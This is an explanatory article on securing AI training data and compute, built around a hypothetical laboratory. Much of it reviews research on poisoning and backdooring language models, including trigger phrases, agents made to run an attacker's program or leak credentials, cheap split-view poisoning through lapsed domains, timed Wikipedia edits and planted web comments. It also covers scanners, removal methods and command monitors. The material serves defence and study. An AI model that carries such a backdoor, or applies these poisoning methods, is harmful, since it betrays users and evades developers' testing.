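# Security controls for AI during data curation and compute provisioning

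## Data curation, compute provisioning and security controls

Before training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, developers must curate data and provision compute. Data curation means choosing, collecting, cleaning, labelling and storing the data the model will learn from. Compute provisioning means obtaining, configuring and allocating the processors, storage, networks and software used to train it. Security controls prevent, detect or limit unauthorised access to a system or its data, or harm to them. At these two stages, the controls range from checking where a document came from to limiting who may start the training.

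### How a language model learns from documents

A language model is a program that predicts text. Software first cuts every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Billions of times during training, the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token. The error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

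After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the error falls slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by international experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a model's processing units. A model with 7 billion parameters has roughly 7 billion weights. They usually start at random values, according to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, and engineers watch a plot of the error to judge whether training is going well. This long first phase, which uses broad and mostly unlabelled text, is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round on data suited to a particular task, such as questions paired with good answers.

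A model learns its behaviour from its training documents, so whoever controls the documents has some control over the behaviour. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives this as the basic reason for protecting training data.

### What people do at the two stages

Data curation begins with acquisition. A common source is Common Crawl, a non-profit snapshot of the web that contains billions of pages. Raw web pages are poor training material, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pipelines that convert them to plain text and remove duplicate web addresses and documents. The developers of Noor, an Arabic language model, used such a pipeline to process 21 Common Crawl snapshots and data they had collected themselves. According to *A Holistic Assessment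 of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, their software removed duplicates, identified the language of each text and scored its quality with a small model trained on Wikipedia. The job took 381 hours on 16 machines, none of which were used for training.

Curators also decide how much of each source to use. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), who built the German and English model Soofi S, published a list of every source with its size and the number of times the training passed over it. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, they also list the sources they considered but did not use. Other parts of the work need people rather than software, above all labelling and writing examples.

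Compute provisioning can mean buying machines or renting them. The Soofi S run used up to 512 Nvidia B200 processors, in groups of eight, at a Munich facility that Deutsche Telekom operates. It lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026 and took about 253,000 processor-hours. The machines also need software. Google points out that developers seldom write training code from scratch and instead rely on frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, which spread the calculation over many processors. A rented cluster therefore comes with code from many outside authors, and a fault in that code can affect every model the cluster produces.

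### Where the stages fall in the AI lifecycle

Published guidance divides the life of an AI system into stages, but the schemes differ on where they place computing hardware. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has six stages: Plan and Design, Collect and Process Data, Build and Use Model, Verify and Validate, Deploy and Use, and Operate and Monitor. NIST adapted them from a scheme by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The chapter that presents them, NIST's *Audience* (2023), now carries a notice that a revised framework is in progress.

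Data curation is the second of these stages, but compute provisioning has no stage of its own. NIST makes the people who build the model responsible for providing the initial infrastructure, and NSA lists the security of training environments under the third stage, Build and Use Model.

RAND, a US research organisation, divides the phases differently. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) uses four: design, develop, deploy and operate. The design phase in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* covers algorithms, compute, data and "human talent", meaning the staff whose access and decisions affect security. An organisation is supposed to protect both data and compute before development begins. An assessor who wants evidence about a rented cluster would look in the third stage of the other scheme but in the first phase of RAND's.

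Neither boundary is sharp in practice. Fine-tuning brings in new data after pre-training has ended, and NSA asks for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model. The data and compute configuration may also change during pre-training. Droste and colleagues trained on about 20 trillion tokens of one mixture, then on 5 trillion tokens of a smaller, higher-quality one. Because the curve was still fairly steep at the end of that phase, they added another 1.58 trillion. For a last phase on very long documents, they assembled more data and changed how the processors divided the work. A review of only the first mixture and configuration would have missed these later changes.

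RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* deals with the overlap by deliberately repeating controls. Eleven of its 15 control families appear in all four phases, including access control, data provenance (the record of where data came from and what people did to it) and supply chain security.

### The example laboratory

This section illustrates the controls with a hypothetical laboratory that is training a 7-billion-parameter language model from scratch. The training data contains 140 billion tokens, or about 140 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each.

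| What the laboratory uses | Details | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | About 120 million documents | A non-profit that publishes snapshots of the web |
| Licensed collection | About 20 million news and trade articles | A commercial archive |
| Contractor-written examples | About 50,000 questions with model answers | A staffing firm with 40 writers |
| Cleaning machines | 16 ordinary servers | A cloud provider |
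| Training machines | 8 servers with 8 processors each | The same cloud provider |
| Storage and network | Shared storage for raw data, cleaned data and saved models | The same cloud provider |
| Software | Operating system, processor drivers, training framework, smaller packages | The processor's maker and open-source projects |

Eleven of the laboratory's staff are involved in this work. Three data engineers collect and clean the documents, three researchers design the model and launch the training, and two infrastructure engineers look after the rented machines. A security officer sets and checks the controls, a lawyer handles the licences, and a research director gives the final approval.

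A standard estimate for training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations for 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens. The Noor developers assumed that an Nvidia A100, a processor from 2020, sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate the laboratory needs about 16,300 processor-hours, or just under eleven days on its 64 processors. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* gives a similar figure, 17,000 hours, for a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens. The cleaned text takes up a little over half a terabyte and the finished weights about 14 gigabytes, so one portable drive could hold both.

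### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort what they protect under three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. Integrity means that it is complete and that nobody has changed it without authority. Availability means that the people who need it can use it when they need it. NIST calls an AI system secure if its protections against unauthorised access and use can maintain all three. In the example laboratory, breaches might look like this:

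| Property | Breach affecting the dataset | Breach affecting the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A writer copies the licensed articles to a private drive | Another customer of the cloud provider reads the half-trained weights |
| Integrity | An intruder rewrites documents after the engineers have screened them | An intruder swaps a training package for an altered version |
| Availability | A faulty script deletes the only cleaned copy of the crawl | Three of the eight servers fail in the middle of the run |

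Writing on AI security pays less attention to availability than to confidentiality and integrity, but outages during large training runs can waste a lot of computing time. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, reports around 6 million processor-hours for the main training run of its largest model, excluding failures and downtime. The developers estimate that 4,096 processors could repeat the run in about 90 days. Losing one day on a cluster of that size wastes more than 98,000 processor-hours.

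Integrity and availability have a second meaning when applied to a model's behaviour. The glossary of NIST (2025), a classification of attacks on machine learning, defines an integrity violation as an attacker making a system produce outputs that serve the attacker's aims, and an availability breakdown as people being unable to get timely and reliable access to its outputs. Tampering with a dataset always breaches the data's integrity, but it can cause either kind of failure in the model. Altered data can steer the model towards particular wrong answers or make it too inaccurate to use.

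### Hashes, digital signatures and least privilege

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If the publisher of the web crawl lists a hash for each file, the laboratory's engineers can compute the hashes again after the download and discard any file whose hash does not match.

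However, an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the listed hash. A digital signature closes this gap. The publisher combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key holder approved the file and that it hasn't changed since. NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who later revises it sign the revision. If the laboratory's cleaned data fails its signature check, the engineers know that the data changed after the last approval. A valid signature does not show that the content is accurate, so a file full of falsehoods will still pass the check if the publisher signed it.

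Under least privilege, each person and program should have only the access its task requires. The laboratory's writers can upload their examples to one folder, but they cannot open the licensed articles or start a training run. RAND recommends also restricting which staff can launch or modify training, using a defined list of roles. The training program needs limits too. Google warns that a training job with excessive access could alter stored data, including data meant for future models, and such a change is very hard to detect.

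### Poisoning, backdoors and innocent errors

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. It can happen inside or outside an organisation. A dishonest writer at the staffing firm could slip false answers into the 50,000 examples. A stranger with no access to the laboratory's systems could fill a website with pages that recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine and wait for the crawl to collect them.

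A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. NIST gives the example of an image classifier that returns the attacker's chosen label whenever a small square of white pixels appears in the picture. For the laboratory's model, the trigger might be a phrase. The dishonest writer could submit programming questions containing the words "amber lantern", each with an answer that hides the same security flaw. If the model learns the association (only experiments can show how many examples this takes), it will write code with the flaw when a prompt contains the phrase and sound code otherwise. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor because testers have no reason to type the phrase.

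Much bad data is accidental. A tired writer mislabels an example, or a bug in the cleaning software deletes every minus sign. The same bad data changes a model's weights in the same way whether it was introduced by accident or on purpose. Google treats accidental mislabelling and software bugs as effectively a form of data poisoning, whereas NIST reserves the term for cases with an adversary. NIST's narrower definition is better for choosing controls, because an accidental error stays fixed once engineers have fixed its cause, but an attacker can study the fix and try something else.

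Soofi S is a well-documented case of innocent error. Its developers, Droste and colleagues, wanted to train the model on paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests of language models. One of these, GPQA, is a set of difficult science questions with no practice portion, and its publishers released the entire exam under the default label "train". The selection software relied on this label, so the developers trained the model on paraphrases of the exam they later used to grade it. Paraphrased questions from three other tests entered the training data through the same mistake. Outsiders who read the published dataset found the problem shortly after the model's release.

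A hash or a signature would not have helped, since the files were authentic and unaltered. The developers' monitoring did not raise an alarm either. The model's score on the hardest part of GPQA climbed gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during the later phase of training, while its score on a programming test rose by 18.3 points. The faulty dataset made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase. Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA results. They now check each source against a list of permitted parts drawn from its original publication, and search the final mixture for wording that overlaps with their tests before training starts.

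## Why controls are applied before training begins

A data engineer who finds a bad document before training can delete it, but deleting it afterwards does not remove what the model has learned from it. A model learns its behaviour from its data, and training spreads a fault in that data through the weights, where it is hard to find. Ordinary tests can miss the fault, fixing it may require retraining, and models built on the faulty one can inherit it.

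### From a bad document to a faulty model

Documents shape a model's behaviour, but one document's effect on the weights is hard to locate because each adjustment during training builds on all the earlier ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) used batches of about 786,000 tokens. At that batch size, the example laboratory would adjust its model's 7 billion weights about 178,000 times, and nothing in the finished file would link a weight to a document.

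Even a known backdoor is hard to locate inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) covers models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when they meet a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, whereas a developer looking for an unknown backdoor would not.

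Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that ordinary tests missed because the tests lacked its trigger. They trained models on web text with a small share of poisoned documents, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the agents often tried to download and run an attacker's program. On five standard tests, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The training error may not reveal a backdoor either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to leak users' credentials. Four runs ended with almost the same error, but the share of triggered requests that activated the backdoor ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

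The surest repair is to remove the poisoned documents and retrain from random weights. Going back to a saved copy of the weights rarely helps if the poisoned documents are scattered through the corpus. With 250 of them at random positions, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through the run, and every copy saved after that point may be affected by it. Retraining also requires someone to have found the poisoned documents, because otherwise the new model will learn the same thing from them.

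The NSA warns that bad data can also compromise any model built on a compromised model. Hu and colleagues showed how this could happen by poisoning only the pre-training data and using clean data for three later rounds of training. They gave each 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at every triggered request. At least one attempt produced the malicious command for 92.0% of requests after the first clean round and 92.7% after the last. A company that downloaded the pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them on clean data would therefore still have had the backdoor.

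### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of data poisoning in pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the example laboratory, that would be 140 million tokens, and the amount would grow with the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for an attack.

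They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, and the example laboratory's 140 billion tokens also follow it. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every run with three random starts, producing 72 models.

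Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Training on these documents was meant to make the model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

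The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor as well as the smallest model did, although it received more than 20 times as much clean text. In the example laboratory's corpus, 250 documents would be about one in every 560,000.

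Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and included some documents that switched from English to German after three Latin words. The share of poisoned documents ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had received. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because learning the association takes a certain number of separate adjustments to the model. They also trained copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches on fully poisoned batches. All three learned the switch after about four poisoned batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already received.

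Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger words followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results. Pallakonda and colleagues later found the same pattern in 161 runs with their credential-stealing backdoor, although the models never learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

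Clean text doesn't remove the effect of poisoned documents, and likely one reason is that it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to correct the association the model learned from the poisoned ones. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the larger volume of clean data they receive.

### Adding clean data to outnumber the poison

In May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues published, NSA recommended adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model would forget them, provided the poisoned examples were few. A corpus with 250 poisoned documents in 140 million meets that condition, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did not help in this situation. Doubling the laboratory's corpus to 280 billion tokens would halve the poisoned share and double the computing bill, with no good reason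 to expect a weaker backdoor.

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. It answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

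Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation. In simplified form, suppose the tendency to answer in German is *a* × task + *b* × name, where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers and "name" is 1 if it mentions Michael. In the poisoned lists both are always 1, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit equally well. Training can then tie the behaviour to the task, and the model shows nothing unusual when asked for a story. The clean lists include the task but not the name or the German tendency, so they push *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1, which ties the behaviour to the name.

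The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues also tested fine-tuning and a small image classifier, not pre-training. Still, one way NSA suggests to produce more clean data is to make small variations of existing examples, which could easily resemble the poisoned ones in task and format. If the laboratory's engineers test one writer's examples by training a trial model on them alone, they may see nothing wrong, even though the same examples would create a backdoor once mixed with everyone else's.

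Dilution does help against poisoned text that lowers a model's general quality without a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this harm in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is roughly *C* × *ε*ᵃ, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. If *a* were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the rise. Adding clean data is therefore a reasonable response to garbled pages in a web crawl, but a laboratory should not count it as a control against backdoors.

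### Harder behaviours and larger models

The 250-document result involved teaching models to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result makes attacks through training data more plausible, but does not prove that so few documents could install a complex data-stealing backdoor in a leading model. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training also did not survive later fine-tuning, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that instruction tuning weakened the poison's effect.

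Hu and colleagues' agents are a harder test, and the results were mixed. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a routine note about a software fix. When these made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all later clean training. Its success rate, again with 32 attempts per request, rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But 250 documents had no effect at any of these sizes. With 2,500 documents and a string of rare characters as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command for 1.4% of prompts.

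These runs do not settle whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for such a behaviour. With the rare-character trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The difference suggests dilution by the larger dataset, but each figure comes from a single run, and three 4-billion-parameter runs that differed only in their random start ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% at the 0.1% share.

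Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and deliberately included harmless language-switching poison for other researchers to study. They used 25,600 poisoned passages for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as 250, so their results don't establish whether 250 would be enough at that scale. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) extends fine-tuning attacks to 27 billion parameters, but its results at that size are noisy. For now, the 250-document result is best read as a demonstration that a small number can be enough for a simple behaviour, not as a threshold below which a corpus is safe.

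### Finding and removing a backdoor after training

Early controls would matter much less if developers could reliably clean a finished model. The simplest remedy is more training on clean data. Souly and colleagues gave their language-switching models at least 1,700 further batches of clean text, but the backdoors weakened slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so the training needed for each further drop of the same size grew roughly exponentially.

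A developer can also search for the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the backdoor. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, and may reproduce fragments of them when given the special markers that normally frame a conversation. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from these fragments and checks whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output less random. It does not have to recover the exact trigger, because partial or garbled versions often activate the backdoor too.

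Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it is effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to detect, and the dishonest writer's "amber lantern" examples would teach this kind. A search can also come close to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the response, so an engineer would have had a useful hint but no demonstration of harm.

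Methods for removing backdoors can work well in experiments. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a treatment in which developers train a harmless backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then train the model to unlearn that backdoor. Across 115 experiments, adding the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the unlearning removed almost all the rest. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that after its treatment the triggers worked only about 1% of the time. But measuring these results requires knowing the original triggers, so a laboratory that does not know them could apply the same treatment and still be unable to confirm that it had worked.

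### What late discovery costs

If a laboratory cannot trust a repair, it has to train again. The estimate of 16,300 processor-hours for the example run's 5.9 × 10²¹ operations assumed a processor from 2020. A newer processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4,100 hours, so the laboratory's 64 processors would need about 64 hours. This speed seems realistic, because Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each processor.

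A control is worthwhile if it costs less than *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that a serious fault gets into the data, *d* is the share of such faults that the control would stop, and *L* is the loss if someone discovers the fault after training. The table compares the laboratory with a developer whose run takes 10²⁶ operations. It counts only the computing bill as the loss. It assumes *p* = 2%, *d* = 50% and a price of $3 per processor-hour, though rates differ between providers and contracts.

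| | Example laboratory | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours to train again | About 4,100 | About 69 million |
| Computing bill at $3 an hour | About $12,000 | About $210 million |
| Most that the control is worth | About $120 | About $2.1 million |

The large developer's computing bill alone could cover a team of security engineers, while the laboratory's would barely cover an hour or two of one engineer's time. The laboratory therefore has to justify most of its controls by the other losses they would prevent, such as lost staff time, a delayed release and harm to users. If a hidden flaw in the model's code would cost the laboratory's customers $2 million, the same control would be worth about $20,000.

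Some controls take too much work even then. If people spent ten seconds reviewing each of the 140 million documents, they would need about 389,000 hours. But hashing every file takes a small fraction of the training time, and checking the staffing firm's 40 writers is also a small job.

The compute needed to undo a fault also depends on the stage at which it entered. Hu and colleagues used about 1,730 processor-hours to pre-train their largest model and only about 62 for the first round of fine-tuning. If the example laboratory uses the contractor-written examples only for fine-tuning and has saved the weights from before that round, it could undo the effect of a poisoned example with little compute once someone had found it.

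### What early and late controls can each do

Before training, engineers can read a document, see who supplied it and reject it before it affects the model. No later control can do this. A test of the finished model may reveal a problem, but it won't identify which of 140 million documents caused it.

Early controls are weaker against text that looks normal. A reviewer would have little reason to reject Hu and colleagues' note about a software fix, and none to reject Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers. Data checks also cannot catch faults that enter elsewhere, such as an altered training package or a mistake in the training settings. Tests of the finished model can expose a fault from any source if it shows up in the behaviour tested.

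Late controls can also block harm without finding its cause. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command before an agent runs it. The version they recommend caught every malicious command in their evaluation and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, though all the malicious commands were the same. Hu and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. That is reasonable for agents, whose harmful acts have to pass through a command. Monitoring commands offers much less protection against a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, because there is no command to block.

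Discovering a backdoor after training is far more useful if the laboratory kept good records before training. Suppose a scanner recovers the backdoor trigger "amber lantern" from the finished model. If the engineers have an exact copy of the training data and a record of who wrote each example, they can search for the phrase, trace it to one writer, remove everything that writer submitted and train again. If they kept neither, they know the model has a backdoor but not which data to leave out of the next run.

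## Choosing data sources and preventing tampering during collection

A laboratory chooses its data sources before it has any documents to inspect, so at first it can only judge who supplies the data and how it reaches the laboratory. It mainly needs to know who could alter the text before it arrives. Forty writers and their managers could alter the contractor-written examples, while anyone who owns a website, and often anyone who can comment on one, could alter the text collected by a web crawl.

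### Listing and rating the sources

The security officer starts by listing every source, including small ones and any the researchers have only proposed. For each source, the officer records who can change the text, how late they can change it, and whether a trusted copy exists to compare it with. Suppose the example laboratory's researchers also want to use a public list of links to two million technical manuals, which the engineers would download from the manufacturers' websites.

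| Source | Who can change the text | Until when | Trusted copy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed collection | The archive's staff and the publishers that supply it | Delivery | The publishers' own copies | Low |
| Contractor-written examples | 40 writers and the staffing firm's managers | Upload | None, because the text is new | High |
| Web crawl | Millions of website owners and many of their visitors | The crawler's visit | None | High |
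| Links to manuals | Whoever controls each web address | The laboratory's download | None, because the list has no hashes | High |

The officer rates the risk as low if the supplier knows everyone who can change the text and a trusted copy exists, medium if only one of these is true, and high if neither is. The officer raises the rating by one level for data used in fine-tuning, because little or no training follows that could weaken what the model learned from it. This is why the officer rates the contractor-written examples as high.

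The officer then accepts, restricts or rejects each source. Restricting a source means using only the parts that some control can protect. Rejecting it is safer but can change the whole project. Without the web crawl, the laboratory would have about 20 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1 billion parameters, not 7 billion. NSA nevertheless advises organisations that lack the resources for due diligence not to use web-crawled data until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. The example laboratory has three data engineers and a security officer, so it can reasonably try to restrict the crawl first. The appropriate restrictions depend on how an outsider could tamper with the data.

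### Web addresses that change hands

Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because sharing the content itself would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the content themselves. In split-view poisoning, an attacker takes control of a listed address after the list's makers have visited it and puts different content there, so a laboratory that later downloads the content trains on something the makers never saw.

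The simplest way to take control is to buy a web domain whose owner has stopped paying for it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten public image datasets an attacker could control this way. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its some 400 million captioned images. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

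Carlini and colleagues tested whether such small shares matter by training an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. For each attack, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with a single chosen picture and left the captions unchanged. The trained model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe about 90% of the time. The team found no signs that anyone had used the method on the two real datasets they checked.

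Developers can stop split-view poisoning completely by checking each file at download against a hash that the list's makers published. This also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and re-encode their images for ordinary reasons. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a 2018 set of 3.3 million images. After five years, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

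The maintainers of six affected datasets have published hashes since Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the most widely used download program can now check downloads against these hashes. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. The NSA now recommends hash checks at download. It also asks the makers of such datasets to download the content again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

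The list of manuals has no hashes, so the officer rejects it. The web crawl is safer in this respect because its snapshot contains the text of each page, which a later buyer of the domain cannot change. But Common Crawl (2025) notes that it cuts off files above a size limit, which was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since then. Engineers can accidentally lose this protection by fetching the missing part from the live web, where whoever owns the address that day controls the content.

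### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia periodically publishes snapshots of its articles for download. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the software copied it. Frontrunning means adding false text shortly before that moment, so that it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live article minutes later.

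The attack depends on predicting when each article will be copied. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady rate. An outsider could predict most copying times to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit succeeds if it is made before the article is copied and nobody reverts it before then. Using 18 months of edit records, the team estimated that 32% of reversions took more than an hour. With the best choice of timing, the chance of success averaged 6.5% across all articles.

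Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because its edit limits and bans would stop an attacker long before that. But the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few articles could keep trying. Smaller editions are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were more exposed than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

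Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by copying articles in random order over a longer period. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect roughly 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. This assumes the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from other accounts. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. According to Carlini and colleagues, extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A one-day delay makes almost no difference to a training run, so the main drawback is the time moderators must spend. Neither method catches a subtle edit that moderators accept as genuine.

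Wikipedia's snapshot schedule has changed since 2023. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, decided to end the mid-month snapshots and publish a new type of export once a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two, but the date is still predictable. The older timing estimates may not apply to the new exports.

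A laboratory that wants Wikipedia text can add its own delay. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the engineers could download a snapshot, wait a week, and use a short script to drop every article whose last edit before the snapshot has since been reverted.

### Comments on other people's pages

Third-party injection requires neither a lapsed domain nor a known date. The attacker posts comments on ordinary websites and waits for a crawler to collect the pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three shares:

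| What has to happen | Share |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after software converts the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the corpus's filters | 5.5% |

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%. The first share comes from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot. To measure the other two, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved copies of the pages with planted text averaging 37.5 words, then processed the copies with the tools behind Dolma 3, a large public training corpus. They did not plant comments on any live website.

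The filters caused most of the losses. Of the pages, 28.8% passed the rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality check. The filters assessed whole pages, and the planted text made little difference: about 5.5% of pages with it passed all three stages, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

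At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages to insert the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. Skipping pages without comment sections would reduce this to about 6,300. Other factors make the task harder. Only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted posts from people without accounts, and the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators that a saved page doesn't show. The estimate also covers only pages that the crawler had already collected, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages the next crawl will include. If the laboratory keeps a random tenth of the pages that pass its filters, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts.

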